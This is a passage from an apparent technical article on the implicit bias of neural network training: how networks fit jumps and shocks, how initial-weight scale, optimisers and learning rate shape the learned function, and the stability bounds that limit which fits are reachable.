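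The results are convergence orders. An order of r means the error shrinks in proportion to m^(−r), where m is the number of neurons. With an order of 1, doubling the number of neurons halves the error.

| Network | Gaussian | Cusp | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 neurons, output weights trained | 2.76 | 1.98 | 0.08 |
| 100 neurons, output weights trained | 1.27 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 neurons, output weights trained | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
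| 100 neurons, output weights fixed | 1.94 | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| Best possible with evenly spaced kinks | 2 | below 1 | below 1/2 |
| Best possible with freely placed kinks | 2 | 2 | unlimited |

At 100 neurons with trained output weights, doubling the network cuts the error by 59% for the Gaussian, 14% for the cusp and less than 3% for the step. The order for the step is unlimited in the last row because two well-placed kinks can already fit it arbitrarily closely. Evenly spaced kinks would still do far better than the trained networks. They are about 2/m apart, so the ramp is that wide, and by the h/12 formula the root of the squared error falls like m^(−1/2).

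Individual entries are noisy. With fixed output weights, the order for the Gaussian reached 5.16 at 316 neurons and fell back to 0.93 at 1,000. The order describes only how fast the error falls as the network grows, so the lower orders for trained output weights don't mean larger errors. But the step had the lowest order at every width, whether the output weights were fixed or trained.

The weights help explain why. The natural hand-made solution has output weights of 1/h, but in networks of 1,000 neurons the weights for the step never exceeded 5 during training. According to Gentile and Welper, trained networks tend to stack many lower steps with smaller output weights instead. This sharing among copies, described above, has a limit. Their formula divides the network's output by √m, so if no output weight exceeds 5, the kinks of 1,000 neurons can add up to at most 158, and the ramp cannot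 be narrower than about 0.013. The 2,000 training points were on average only 0.001 apart.

The experiment had no penalty on large weights, so weight decay cannot explain the wide ramp. A likelier cause is the weakening gradient towards steeper slopes, though Adam's rescaling should partly offset it. The kinks were not stuck either, since their final positions had adapted somewhat to the target, which could not happen in the strictly lazy regime.

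Gentile and Welper also proved a guarantee for the version with fixed output weights, but the guaranteed order is below 1/24, which even the trained networks mostly exceeded. The proof treats training as a continuous flow. In *Approximation and Gradient Descent Training with Neural Networks*, Welper (2024) extended it to gradient descent with finite steps and obtained the same order.

### Networks that do fit jumps

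Later experiments have produced much steeper functions, with stronger optimisers or deeper networks. Morrow and colleagues used networks with at most 2,000 parameters and replaced ReLU with tanh, a smooth S-shaped function. They trained the networks for 5,000 epochs with Adam, then switched to a second-order method, which uses the curvature of the loss as well as its gradient. Training points near the jump from 0 to 4 were about 0.0015 apart, so the run that fitted them perfectly must have reached a slope of more than 2,500.

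To fit the jumps on the training grid, the hidden neurons came to compute extreme functions, which sometimes produced narrow spikes between training points. Morrow and colleagues saw no such spikes when they trained the same kinds of network on a continuous, wavy target. The spikes barely affect the average squared error, but they make the largest error unpredictable.

Feng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Spectral Bias via Cross-Attention*, fitted a checkerboard that jumps between −1 and 1 along straight lines in the plane. They trained without weight decay on a grid of 500 by 500 points, and passed the coordinates through a set of random waves before the first trained layer. The relative error on the grid was 0.28%, and 0.04% when an attention mechanism let the network weight the waves differently at different points. With errors that small, almost no grid points can lie halfway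 up a ramp, so the networks' output rose by 2 within a grid spacing of 0.004, a slope of about 500. The waves varied slowly in this example, so most of the steepness must have come from the trained layers. Feng and colleagues measured the error only at the training points, so there could still be misplaced jumps or spikes between them.

### Shocks

The same problem arises in practice when networks are used to model physics. A physics-informed network takes position and time as inputs, and training reduces the amount by which its output violates a given differential equation. A common test is Burgers' equation, in which a smooth wave steepens into a shock. Viscosity gives the shock a finite width, which shrinks as viscosity decreases.

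Standard physics-informed networks often fail at the shock front. In *Physics-informed Fourier Basis Neural Network for Fluid Mechanics* (2025), the standard network followed the solution closely until the shock formed at about t = 0.45, and its error stayed high afterwards. *Gen-PINNs* (2026) reports a relative error of 35% for a standard network, which mainly missed the turning points near the shock. In *A Gaussian-based spatially weighted loss formulation for Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Shocks* (2026), the standard network had an error of 9.1% at a viscosity of 0.001, concentrated along the shock line. Weighting the loss differently across locations lowered the error to 3.7%, so part of the difficulty came from the loss rather than from what the network could represent.

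In *Rationally Linearized MLPs* (2026), however, an ordinary tanh network with four hidden layers of 128 neurons reproduced the shock sharply at a viscosity of about 0.003, in a single run. Two networks with about 40% fewer parameters smeared it.

*Comparison of neural and spline representations for physics-informed learning* (Duvigneau, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on depth. Duvigneau solved the same two problems with tanh networks of many shapes, five runs each. One was a fairly smooth travelling shock, and the other was Poisson's equation with a gentle, wave-like solution.

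| Network | Parameters | Average error, travelling shock | Average error, gentle waves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hidden layer of 64 neurons | 257 | 0.0166 | 0.00015 |
| 3 hidden layers of 8 neurons | 177 | 0.00036 | 0.0031 |

The deeper network was 47 times as accurate on the shock, despite having fewer parameters, but 21 times less accurate on the gentle waves. This fits the arithmetic of chains, in which depth lowers the weight penalty for steep slopes and raises it for gentle ones. The support is only indirect, because these networks were trained without a weight penalty and the two problems differ in more than steepness.

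Physics-informed training is also an imperfect test of how networks learn jumps in general, because the loss contains the network's slopes as well as its values. Even a corner can cause trouble, because the slope jumps there. Taylor, Pardo and Muñoz-Matute (2024), in *Regularity-Conforming Neural Networks (ReCoNNs) for solving Partial Differential Equations*, fitted a continuous curve with one corner, using a loss that compared both values and slopes. The error in the slope was 4.9% for a tanh network with three hidden layers of 20 neurons and 28.1% for a ReLU network of the same size, although a ReLU network's output consists of straight segments joined at corners.

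Taylor and colleagues attribute the error to the gradient. The derivative of this loss with respect to the weights involves the second derivative of ReLU, which is zero everywhere except for an infinitely narrow spike at the kink, and random sample points miss the spike. So the network could easily represent the corner, but the gradient provided almost no information about where to put it. When they built a corner into the network at the known position and trained only its size, the error in the slope fell to 0.48%.

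## The same network started small and started large

Even without weight decay, two copies of a network that differ only in the scale of their starting weights can fit the same data with different functions, because the gradient of each weight depends on the current size of the others.

### How neurons grow from a small start

To keep the equations short, we can append a constant 1 to every input, so that each neuron's bias becomes the last entry of its weight vector w. The network is then f(x) = Σ aᵢ·ReLU(wᵢ·x). Suppose that the loss is half the average squared error over n data points, and that the learning rate is so small that training is practically continuous. The weights of neuron i then change as follows:

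daᵢ/dt = wᵢ·Dᵢ

dwᵢ/dt = aᵢDᵢ

Dᵢ = (1/n)·Σ (yₖ − f(xₖ))·xₖ

The sum adds the inputs from all data points where the neuron is active, each multiplied by the network's remaining error at that point.

These equations imply that aᵢ² and |wᵢ|² change at the same rate, 2aᵢ(wᵢ·Dᵢ), so the difference between them stays constant throughout training. *Gradient Dynamics of Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* (Williams, Trager and colleagues, 2019) shows that this difference largely determines whether a neuron's kink moves. If all weights start at around 0.001, the difference is about a millionth, so a neuron that grows to a size near 1 must have |aᵢ| and |wᵢ| almost equal. Weight decay on all parameters, including biases, produces the same balance, which fits Boursier and Flammarion's finding that starting with small weights led to few kinks even when biases were unpenalised.

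For a balanced neuron, let r be the common size of |a| and |w|, u the direction of w, and s the sign of a. The equations become

dr/dt = s(u·D)·r

du/dt = s(D − (u·D)u)

As long as the network's output is negligible, the errors equal the targets, and D depends only on the data and on where the neuron is active. The size r then grows exponentially, and it grows faster the better the neuron's direction fits the data. The second equation does not contain r, so a tiny neuron turns as fast as a large one. Growing from 0.001 to 1 at a rate of 1 takes 6.9 units of time, and growing from 0.000001 to 1 takes 13.8, but the turning takes equally long in both cases. If the neurons start small enough, they finish nearly all their turning before the network's output becomes noticeable. Researchers call this phase early alignment.

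A neuron with a positive output weight stops turning when it points along its own D. D changes only when the neuron becomes active or inactive at some data point, so there are often only a few such directions. The neurons gather along them, which is the condensation that Xu and colleagues describe.

Of the four points used earlier, (0,0), (1,0), (2,1) and (3,3), only the last two have nonzero targets, so only they contribute to D at the start. For any neuron active at both, D = (1·(2, 1) + 3·(3, 1))/4 = (2.75, 1). All neurons with positive output weights that are active at x = 2 or x = 3 turn towards this direction, which puts their kinks at x = −1/2.75 ≈ −0.36. Neurons with negative output weights turn away until they are inactive at both points, and neurons that start inactive at both don't move.

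The kink at −0.36 lies to the left of all the data, so the growing function is at first a straight line over the data. It soon becomes too high at x = 0 and x = 1, and these errors push the kink to the right. The kink passes both points and settles at 1.5, where 2·ReLU(x − 1.5) fits all four points exactly. If the network starts small enough, no other neurons grow appreciably in the meantime, and it ends with a single kink. Of the three fits that tied when the biases were free, training from a small start reaches the one with the fewest neurons, which also has the sharpest corner.

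### The fastest group finishes first

Fitting other data sets takes more than one group of neurons. Suppose two groups have settled in different directions and grow exponentially, one at a rate of 1 and the other at 0.5. From a starting size ε, the faster group reaches 1 at time ln(1/ε). By then the slower group has reached ε·e^(0.5·ln(1/ε)), which is √ε. A balanced neuron's effect on the output is proportional to the square of its size, so the two groups' effects on the output differ even more than their weights do.

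| Starting size | Time when the faster group reaches 1 | Size of the slower group | Size squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| 0.000001 | 13.8 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |

The first row is only illustrative, because at a starting size of 0.5 the output is not negligible and the growth rates change from the outset. With a starting size of 0.001, the faster group fits its part of the data while the slower group contributes almost nothing.

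*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) proves a general version for the early training of two-layer networks that are linear in each layer's weights. When the fastest-growing direction reaches a size of about 1, the rest has a size of about ε^(1 − s₂/s₁), where ε is the starting size and s₁ and s₂ are the highest and second-highest growth rates. The rest is therefore still small at that point only if the two rates differ clearly. If they are 1 and 0.9, a starting size of 0.001 leaves the rest at about 0.5, and bringing it down to 0.03 would take a starting size of 10^(−15).

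Once the faster group has fitted its data, its D is zero and it stops growing. The loss then barely changes until the slower group has grown too. In the example with a start of 0.001, the slower group takes until time 13.8, if the two groups fit separate data points. The loss falls in steps, with long plateaus between them. On each plateau the weights are near a saddle point, where the gradient is zero even though the loss would fall in some directions, so this pattern is called saddle-to-saddle learning.

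During each stage the network behaves like a smaller one. Two ReLU neurons whose weights are proportional receive proportional gradients, so they stay proportional and act as one. Zhang and colleagues prove that this holds for many architectures, and that the best solution of a narrow network is always a point of zero gradient in a wider one. They therefore measure a function's simplicity by the number of effective units it needs, such as neurons or attention heads. In their simulations of ReLU networks, this number rose from one to two during training. The increase adds kinks to the function but does not restrict its slopes.

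The cause of the stages depends on the architecture. In linear attention, a simplified form of the mechanism inside transformers, a unit grows faster as it gets larger, roughly as dv/dt = v². Units that follow this same law therefore separate if they start at different sizes. If one starts at 0.002 and another at 0.001, the first reaches 1 at time 499, when the second has only reached about 0.002. With more units, the largest starting values lie closer together, so widening the layer shortened the plateaus in these networks. Widening had little effect in linear networks, where the data determine the growth rates.

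A small start is not necessary either. Zhang and colleagues also started linear networks with large weights that lay close to those of a much narrower network. The loss fell quickly at first and then went through the usual plateaus. They conjecture that the plateaus depend on the distance from such a narrow network, and random weights come close to one only when they are small.

### What is proved for ReLU networks

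Zhang and colleagues' growth theorems do not cover ReLU networks. *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (Town, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) gives the first rigorous proof of stepwise learning for these networks. The proof requires all input vectors to be at right angles to one another, so there can be no more data points than input dimensions. The network has two layers, no biases and exactly balanced starting weights.

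In the limit as the initial weights approach zero, Town and colleagues' network jumps from one saddle point of the loss to the next. At each jump, one neuron grows from zero to its final size and fits every data point where it is active, while the other neurons do not change. A short algorithm predicts the order and times of the jumps from the data and the neurons' starting directions, without training the network. Town and colleagues tested it on a network of six neurons trained on 64 points, and the loss dropped at the predicted times.

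They also compared the result with the smallest weights that fit the points. For networks whose width ranges from about log n to far below 2^(n/2), where n is the number of points, the sum of squared weights ends within a constant factor of the minimum but almost never reaches it. So a small start leads to small weights here, but the theorems about smallest-weight fits describe the outcome only approximately.

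### When the network never fits the data exactly

Early alignment can also leave a network with too few directions to fit every training point. In *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, Boursier and Flammarion (2025) studied data generated by a linear rule with d inputs plus random noise. A wide enough network could fit every point, including the noise, but they proved that with small initial weights and more than about d³·log d samples, a network of any width ends close to the ordinary least-squares solution.

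This follows from the growth equations. With many samples, the noise in D averages out, leaving only two directions that neurons can turn towards. Neurons with positive output weights align roughly with the linear rule, and those with negative ones point the opposite way. Each group then acts as a single neuron and grows until it reaches the least-squares fit on its half of the data, where its D is zero. The network can't fit the noise, because that would require neurons pointing in many other directions. With few samples, there can be far more directions to align with, up to the order of 2^n when the n inputs are at right angles, so the neurons still point in enough different directions to fit all the data.

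In experiments with five inputs and 10,000 neurons, the change came at about 3,000 samples. That is well above d³·log d, which is about 200 for d = 5, but the theorem doesn't specify the constant factor. With 500 samples, the network fitted the training data exactly, but its error on new data was much larger than that of least squares. Only 31% of its neurons pointed closely along the least-squares direction or its opposite. With 5,000 samples, 91% did, and the error on new data was only slightly above that of least squares.

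The theorem assumes that inputs are symmetric around zero and nearly uncorrelated, and that none are close to perpendicular to the true direction. It also requires output weights that start at least twice as large as the input weights. The experiments used ordinary Gaussian inputs and starting weights that violate these conditions, and a few neurons went on to fit individual points. Boursier and Flammarion found similar behaviour with a more complex target and with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. The effect also persisted when they made the learning rate very small, which rules out large learning rates as the only cause.

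The network never fits the irregular part of the data, which is a stronger effect than fitting it late. But that part was pure noise, so the result does not show that a network would also fail to learn a real jump in the data.

### When the kinks stay where they are

When the weights start large, the alignment phase disappears. If |w| is much larger than |a|, the neuron barely turns, because dw/dt = aD is small relative to w, while its output weight changes quickly, because da/dt = w·D is large. Williams and colleagues show that the kinks stay almost fixed when a² − |w|² is strongly negative and can move when it is strongly positive. Under the usual scaling, great width can also produce this lazy regime, in which the kinks barely move, because each of the many neurons has to change only a little for their sum to fit the data.

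The starting kinks then matter much more, and their number depends on how the weights are drawn. Holmes calculated the average number between −1 and 1. When all weights and biases are drawn independently from the same interval, half the neurons have their kink in this range, or 50 out of 100. When the weights are drawn jointly from a ball whose radius matches the range of the biases, about √(2m/π) of m neurons do, or 8 out of 100. Multiplying all weights and biases by the same factor changes neither number, because a kink lies at −b/w.

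With fixed kinks, training only has to choose the output weights. If these start near zero, gradient descent reaches the fit with the smallest sum of their squares. Squares favour spreading: ten neighbouring neurons that each contribute a kink of 0.1 have a sum of 0.1, compared with 1 for a single neuron with a kink of 1. In a wide network this amounts to minimising

∫ f″(x)²/ν(x) dx

where ν(x) is larger where the starting weights put more kinks. If ν is constant, the solution is a natural cubic spline, the classical smooth curve through a set of points. The small-start fits, by contrast, keep ∫|f″(x)| dx low, which allows corners.

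In *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression*, Jin and Montúfar (2020) proved that, after subtracting a suitable straight line from the data, a trained network with one input and one hidden layer of n neurons lies within a distance of order 1/√n of a function that fits the data and minimises a weighted total of squared curvature. The penalty applies to the change from the starting function, so bends in that function can survive training. Uniformly distributed starting weights penalise curvature equally across the data if the biases cover a wide enough range. Gaussian starting weights and biases of equal variance make curvature at x = 2 count 25 times as much as at x = 0. With several inputs and suitable starting weights, the solution is a linear function plus a weighted sum of the cubed distances to the data points.

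Between the two extremes, *Shallow Univariate ReLu Networks as Splines* (2020) found that kinks gather near the data points and that the fit comes close to joining the points with straight lines. On the four points above, these idealised cases would give the following results:

| Start | Fit | Output at x = 1.5 | Total change of slope | Steepest slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very small | One corner at 1.5 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
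| Intermediate | Straight lines between the points | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Lazy, with constant ν | Natural cubic spline | 0.35 | 2.4 | 2.2 |

The spline has no corners, but it has the steepest slope and the largest total change of slope. It also dips to about −0.08 between the first two points, even though both targets there are 0. The lazy regime is therefore smoother only if smoothness means having no corners. Hanin guarantees that a smallest-weight fit is never steeper than the steepest chord, but this guarantee does not apply to the lazy regime.

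The difference is larger for a jump. A cubic spline through many evenly spaced points on a step overshoots the upper level by about 11% of the step's height and undershoots the lower level by the same amount. The smallest-weight fit does neither. Williams and colleagues confirmed that networks can follow such splines by fitting ten points from a square wave. They trained only the output weights, and the network approached the cubic spline as they added neurons.

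Networks in the lazy regime also learn smooth functions first. Jin and Montúfar show that after t steps the network is close to the function that minimises the sum of squared errors plus a curvature penalty proportional to 1/t, so the fit starts heavily smoothed and bends more as training continues. This happens without neurons changing direction and doesn't require plateaus. Some networks leave the lazy regime late in training, which is one explanation of grokking.

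### Deeper networks

In a network with L layers, the gradient for each layer contains the weights of all the other layers as factors. If the weights in every layer start at the same small size r, then r grows at a rate roughly proportional to r^(L−1). With two layers this growth is exponential, but with three or more it is extremely slow at first and then extremely fast.

*A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) shows that the number of layers with small initial weights matters more than the total depth. Suppose r layers, counting from the first, start at scale ε and the rest at scale 1. The length of the first plateau does not depend on ε when r = 1, is proportional to ln(1/ε) when r = 2, and is proportional to ε^(−(r−2)) when r is at least 3. For ε = 0.001, these factors are about 7 for two small layers, 1,000 for three and 1,000,000 for four. A deep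 network that starts with very small weights might not learn anything before training ends.

Rawal and DeWeese's proof covers smooth neurons such as tanh and GELU, for which the difference between the squared weights of neighbouring layers is only approximately constant. It also requires some linear correlation between the inputs and the target, and a stronger correlation shortens the plateau. When the target consists of several nonlinear features and the network has one output, they find that the network leaves the first saddle once, along a single direction that mixes all the features, instead of learning them one after another. The theory does not cover later stages.

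In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025) studied the direction in which the loss falls fastest from zero weights. Along it, the later layers are close to rank one, meaning that nearly all of their output varies along a single direction. The first layers can have higher rank, and in one example the first layer has rank two. The bound on a layer's second-largest component, relative to its largest, tightens slowly with depth, halving only when the layer is 16 times as deep. They conjecture that training then passes through further saddles of increasing rank, but they prove results only about the first escape, from the saddle at zero, and training could leave it along a slower direction.

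### One random example at a time

The results so far mostly describe gradient descent with tiny steps on the full data. In practice, networks train on small random samples, and the noise from sampling could disturb the alignment. Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues (2026) proved in *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* that it does not have to. They studied stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with one example per step, training a two-layer ReLU network without biases to learn a noise-free linear rule from Gaussian inputs.

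With two neurons, an exact fit forces one to point along the rule and the other against it. With four or more, infinitely many exact fits have neurons pointing elsewhere, and SGD would stay at any of them if it started there. From a small start, however, every neuron ends close to one of the two directions. If A is the size of the output weight and B is the part of w along the neuron's final direction, the average early step is approximately

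A → A + (τ/2)·B

B → B + (τ/2)·A

where τ is the rescaled learning rate. The sum A + B grows by a factor of 1 + τ/2 per step and the difference A − B shrinks, so the two become equal. The rest of w receives no push on average and keeps its tiny initial size, so it soon becomes negligible in comparison. Differences in the initial value of A + B persist and determine how much of the final function each neuron carries.

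The fits in which all neurons point along these two directions also have the smallest possible total weight, so here training does come close to a smallest-weight solution without any penalty on the weights. The proof by Tsikouras and colleagues needs a very small learning rate, which must shrink roughly eightfold each time the required error is halved. It therefore does not cover the large learning rates common in practice, which can favour smooth functions for a separate reason.

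### Other optimisers

Gradient descent learns in stages because stronger gradients produce faster growth. Some optimisers weaken this link by design. Muon, which DeepSeek used for its V4 language model, rescales the independent directions that make up each weight matrix's update so that they all have roughly the same strength.

In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) compare gradient descent with a simplified Muon on two-layer linear networks. Gradient descent learns the components of the target one by one, and the wait for a component of strength s is proportional to 1/s. The simplified Muon learns all of them at the same speed and finishes each in a time proportional to √s. If the components have strengths 4 and 1, gradient descent learns the stronger one first, while the simplified Muon finishes the weaker one in half the time it needs for the stronger.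 The simplified Muon avoids the saddles, so it doesn't pass through the sequence of simple intermediate solutions. They also proved that gradient descent adds the heads of a linear attention model one after another, while the simplified Muon trains them all at once.

One of their experiments shows how this can hurt generalization. A linear network received the same four items in seven input formats and had to produce the answer in seven output formats, but it was trained on only 14 of the 49 combinations. When trained with SGD, the network also answered correctly on the other 35, and its shared hidden layer had a rank of about four, the dimension of the task. When trained with simplified Muon, it was just as accurate on the training combinations but failed on most of the others. A two-layer transformer showed a similar difference on new but related data.

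The preference for strong components can help or hurt. Dragutinović and colleagues trained an image network on handwritten digits with one added pixel whose position also revealed the label. When the pixel was faint, SGD relied on the digit for longer and reached a higher peak accuracy on images without the pixel than Muon or Adam did. When the pixel was brighter, SGD learned to use it first, and Muon did better. These experiments measure simplicity by the number or strength of components, so they do not directly show that Muon learns steeper functions.

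Adam should also weaken the stages. Because it rescales the steps, the two groups in the example with growth rates of 1 and 0.5 would move at about the same speed and reach 1 at about the same time. The alignment may remain, since neurons that start near zero and take equal steps with the same signs end up pointing the same way. This would explain why Boursier and Flammarion's networks still stopped short of fitting noisy data even with Adam.

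## Training with large steps and no weight decay

Most results on small initial weights assume a very small learning rate. A larger learning rate limits which functions training can converge to, even without weight decay and regardless of the initial weights, because gradient descent cannot settle where the loss curves too steeply.

### The steepest minimum a learning rate allows

Suppose the loss depends on a single weight θ and equals (k/2)·θ². Its curvature, or second derivative, is k everywhere. Its gradient is kθ, so one step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes θ to (1 − ηk)·θ. With η = 0.1 and k = 15, each step multiplies θ by −0.5, so the weight overshoots the minimum every time but still gets closer to it. With k = 21, each step multiplies θ by −1.1, and the weight moves farther away, however close it started. At the boundary, k = 2/η, each step multiplies θ by −1, so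 the weight alternates between two values.

With many weights, the curvature differs between directions, and the largest curvature determines whether a minimum is stable. A minimum is stable, or flat, for a learning rate η if that curvature is at most 2/η. Mulayoff, Michaeli and Soudry (2021), in *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability*, show that SGD cannot settle stably at a steeper minimum either, because its average step is a step of ordinary gradient descent.

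Training often reaches this limit. According to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), when gradient descent uses the full data, the largest curvature usually rises until it reaches 2/η, where training enters a regime called the edge of stability. Gradient descent therefore moves towards regions of higher curvature at first, rather than flatter ones, until it reaches the limit set by the learning rate.

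### From curvature to changes of slope

Suppose a network with one input and one hidden layer fits every data point exactly, and the loss is half the mean squared error. The curvature of the loss in any direction in weight space is then the squared rate at which the output changes in that direction, averaged over the data points. The curvature is high when a small change to the weights moves the outputs at many points.

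For a neuron a·ReLU(wx + b), let P be the share of data points where it is active, D the average distance of those points from its kink, and M their average position. Averaged over all the data, the output changes by |w|·P·D per unit of a, by |a|·P·|M| per unit of w, and by |a|·P per unit of b. The output bias c moves every output equally, at a rate of 1. The largest curvature is at least the sum of the squares of these average rates:

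largest curvature ≥ 1 + Σ (w²P²D² + a²P²(1 + M²)) ≥ 1 + 2·Σ |a·w|·P²·D·√(1 + M²)

As with the weight penalty, rescaling a neuron changes the curvature but cannot push it below a floor proportional to the size of the kink, |a·w|. Since the curvature at a stable minimum is at most 2/η, this gives the bound that Mulayoff and colleagues proved:

∫ |f″(x)|·g(x) dx ≤ 1/η − 1/2

Here g(x) is the smaller of two values of P²·D·√(1 + M²), one calculated for the data points to the left of x and the other for those to the right. The left side is the total change of slope, with each kink weighted according to its position.

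The bound rules out flat minima for functions that bend sharply in the middle of the data. A common objection to flatness is that rescaling can make any minimum of a ReLU network steeper without changing the function. The bound still holds, because it allows functions without sharp bends to have steep minima.

The weighting falls quickly towards the edge. For data spread evenly from −1 to 1, a network with a single kink could have one of at most the following size:

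| Position of the kink | g | Largest kink, η = 0.5 | Largest kink, η = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 11 | 140 |
| 0.5 | 0.020 | 77 | 1,000 |
| 0.9 | 0.00017 | 8,700 | 113,000 |
| Beyond 1 | 0 | no limit | no limit |

The bound weights a kink at the centre about 800 times as heavily as one at 0.9. The jump among 1,000 evenly spaced points has a total change of slope of 999. If the jump is at the centre, the bound rules out an exact fit unless the learning rate is below about 0.007, but if it is at 0.9, the bound still allows an exact fit at a learning rate of 1.5.

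The proof assumes that no kink lies exactly on a data point. Mulayoff and colleagues also cover kinks on data points, but with a correction that is small only if the network doesn't have many more neurons than it needs to represent the function.

In experiments, networks trained from the same starting weights reached smoother functions with larger learning rates, especially in the middle of the data. The function from the largest learning rate was flat at the centre but bent strongly outside the data, where the bound does not constrain it. In another run, tripling the learning rate close to a minimum made the loss shoot up, and training ended at a different minimum with a smoother function.

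### Noise that training cannot fit

The bound so far applies only to networks that fit the training data exactly. *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extends it to networks that miss some of their targets. For inputs between −1 and 1, the right-hand side becomes 1/η − 1/2 plus the root mean squared error on the training data.

They used it to show that large steps prevent a network from fitting noise exactly. Suppose the true function is zero and the targets at n evenly spaced points are independent random errors with standard deviation σ. An exact fit has to zigzag, because neighbouring targets differ by roughly σ over a distance of 2/(n − 1). Its slope therefore changes by about σn at each of n points, or σn² in all. Gradient descent cannot settle on such a fit unless the step size η is at most of order 1/n², however many neurons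 the network has.

For 1,000 points and σ = 0.5, an exact fit to the noise has a total change of slope of about half a million. Weighted by g, the total is about 18,000, so the bound allows this fit only at learning rates below about 0.00006. It allows a fit to a real step at the centre of the same data at learning rates below 0.007. The ratio between the two limits grows with more data, because the limit for a step shrinks like 1/n and the limit for noise like 1/n². In the wide range between these limits, the bound rules out an exact fit to noise but not to a step, although it does not guarantee that training finds the step.

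Qiao and colleagues also proved that stable solutions do not overfit in the interior of the data, meaning that the gap between training error and error on new data vanishes there as n grows. If the network fits the noisy targets at least as well as the true function does, and its weights stay bounded, its squared error against the true function falls roughly like n^(−4/5). This is the best possible rate for functions with a bounded total change of slope. No kernel method can match it, so networks in the lazy regime can't either. For evenly spread inputs, the interior can be the middle two-thirds of the range.

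The main experiment used a network of 100 neurons and 30 noisy points from a tent-shaped function, with noise level σ = 0.5. With a learning rate of η = 0.4, the network learned a simple function with few kinks, and with η = 0.01 it began to follow the noise. At large learning rates, most neurons had moved their kinks outside the range of the data, in one case beyond x = −800, so they no longer bent the function within that range. The error against the true function was lowest at an intermediate learning rate. A rate large enough to keep the network from fitting noise can also make it flatten a real step, because large rates rule out functions whose slope changes too much.

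The theorems describe every solution that is flat enough, but they don't show that gradient descent reaches a good one. They also depend on the squared error. With the logistic loss, the usual choice for classification, curvature vanishes as predictions become confident. Qiao and Wang (2025), in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, constructed a network that outputs +γ or −γ at n evenly spaced points, matching any set of labels. The largest curvature of the loss at this network is at most of order (n²γ + 1)·e^(−γ). For 100 points, this expression is 4.5 at γ = 10 and 0.0004 at γ = 20, although doubling γ makes every slope of the function twice as steep. Under this loss, flatness constrains the function only between the outermost inputs where its predictions are still uncertain.

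### Many inputs and neural shattering

*The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability in Multivariate Shallow ReLU Networks* (2023) extended the bound for exact fits to networks with several inputs, and proved that some functions violate it at every positive learning rate. In *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025) removed the need for an exact fit and found that with many inputs the bound permits very uneven functions.

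The analysis assumes data spread evenly through a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. A neuron's crease at distance t from the centre counts roughly in proportion to (1 − t)^(d+2), so the weighting falls much faster towards the edge when d is large. The share of the data near the edge also grows with d, because most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball is there.

To see what this permits, consider a neuron that is active only in a thin cap at the edge of the ball:

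f(x) = (1/s)·ReLU(u·x − (1 − s))

Here u is a direction of length 1 and s is the depth of the cap. The neuron outputs 0 nearly everywhere and rises to 1 at the tip of the cap, with a slope of 1/s. Its contribution to the weighted total is s^(d+2)/s = s^(d+1). For a cap of depth 0.1, the slope is 10, and the contribution is 0.01 with one input dimension but 10^(−11) with ten. The neuron can have large weights and hardly affect the curvature, because it is active on so few data points.

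About s^(−(d−1)/2) such caps fit around the ball without overlapping. A network can place one neuron in each cap, with a height of +1 or −1 chosen separately, and the weighted total is still only about s^((d+3)/2). All of these functions meet the stability bound, so flatness cannot distinguish them. The sign in each cap can be learned only from the data in that cap, and if the caps are small enough, each contains too few noisy points to determine it.

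Liang and colleagues used this to prove that no method can guarantee a squared error that falls faster than n^(−2/(d+1)) if the only assumptions are that the true function is bounded and meets such a weighted bound. The same limit applies to any guarantee about the gap between training error and error on new data.

| Inputs | Weight of a crease at 0.9 | Data beyond radius 0.9 | Extra data to halve the guaranteed error, at least |
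|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10^(−4) | 19% | 2.8 times |
| 10 | 10^(−12) | 65% | 45 times |
| 20 | 10^(−22) | 88% | 1,400 times |

For solutions with small weights, the gap between training error and error on new data shrinks like n^(−1/4), where n is the number of training examples. This rate holds for any number of inputs, and halving the gap takes 16 times as much data. The gap also shrinks toward zero for flat solutions, but the rate Liang and colleagues proved is n^(−1/(2d+2)), where d is the number of inputs. With ten inputs, halving that bound takes about four million times as much data. Halving the actual gap takes somewhere between 45 times and four million times as much.

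They observed the same pattern in training and called it neural shattering, because the neurons cut the data into small pieces. The task was to learn a linear function of ten inputs from 512 noisy samples, using a network with 2,048 neurons. With η = 0.9 and no weight decay, the largest curvature stayed near 2/η, as expected at the edge of stability. But each neuron was active on at most 10% of the data and kept large weights. The squared error against the true function was 1.105, about as large as the noise. With η = 0.01 and weight decay of 0.1, all neurons stayed active and the error was 0.055. These two runs differ in both settings, so they don't isolate the effect of the learning rate. But in a separate series with five inputs and no weight decay, raising the learning rate made more neurons specialise in small parts of the data, and the weights of the neurons that remained active grew.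 With one input, larger steps had instead removed kinks from the range of the data.

How badly this affects real data depends on how the data are arranged. Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2025) proved in *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* that if the inputs lie in m-dimensional balls within a larger space, the rate becomes n^(−1/(2m+4)), which depends on m instead of the dimension of the larger space. Images and text may well have such a structure, which would explain why they are harder to overfit than random inputs. Data on the surface of a sphere are the other extreme. Each point sits at the tip of a cap that contains no other data point, so a network can fit arbitrary targets exactly and still meet the stability condition.

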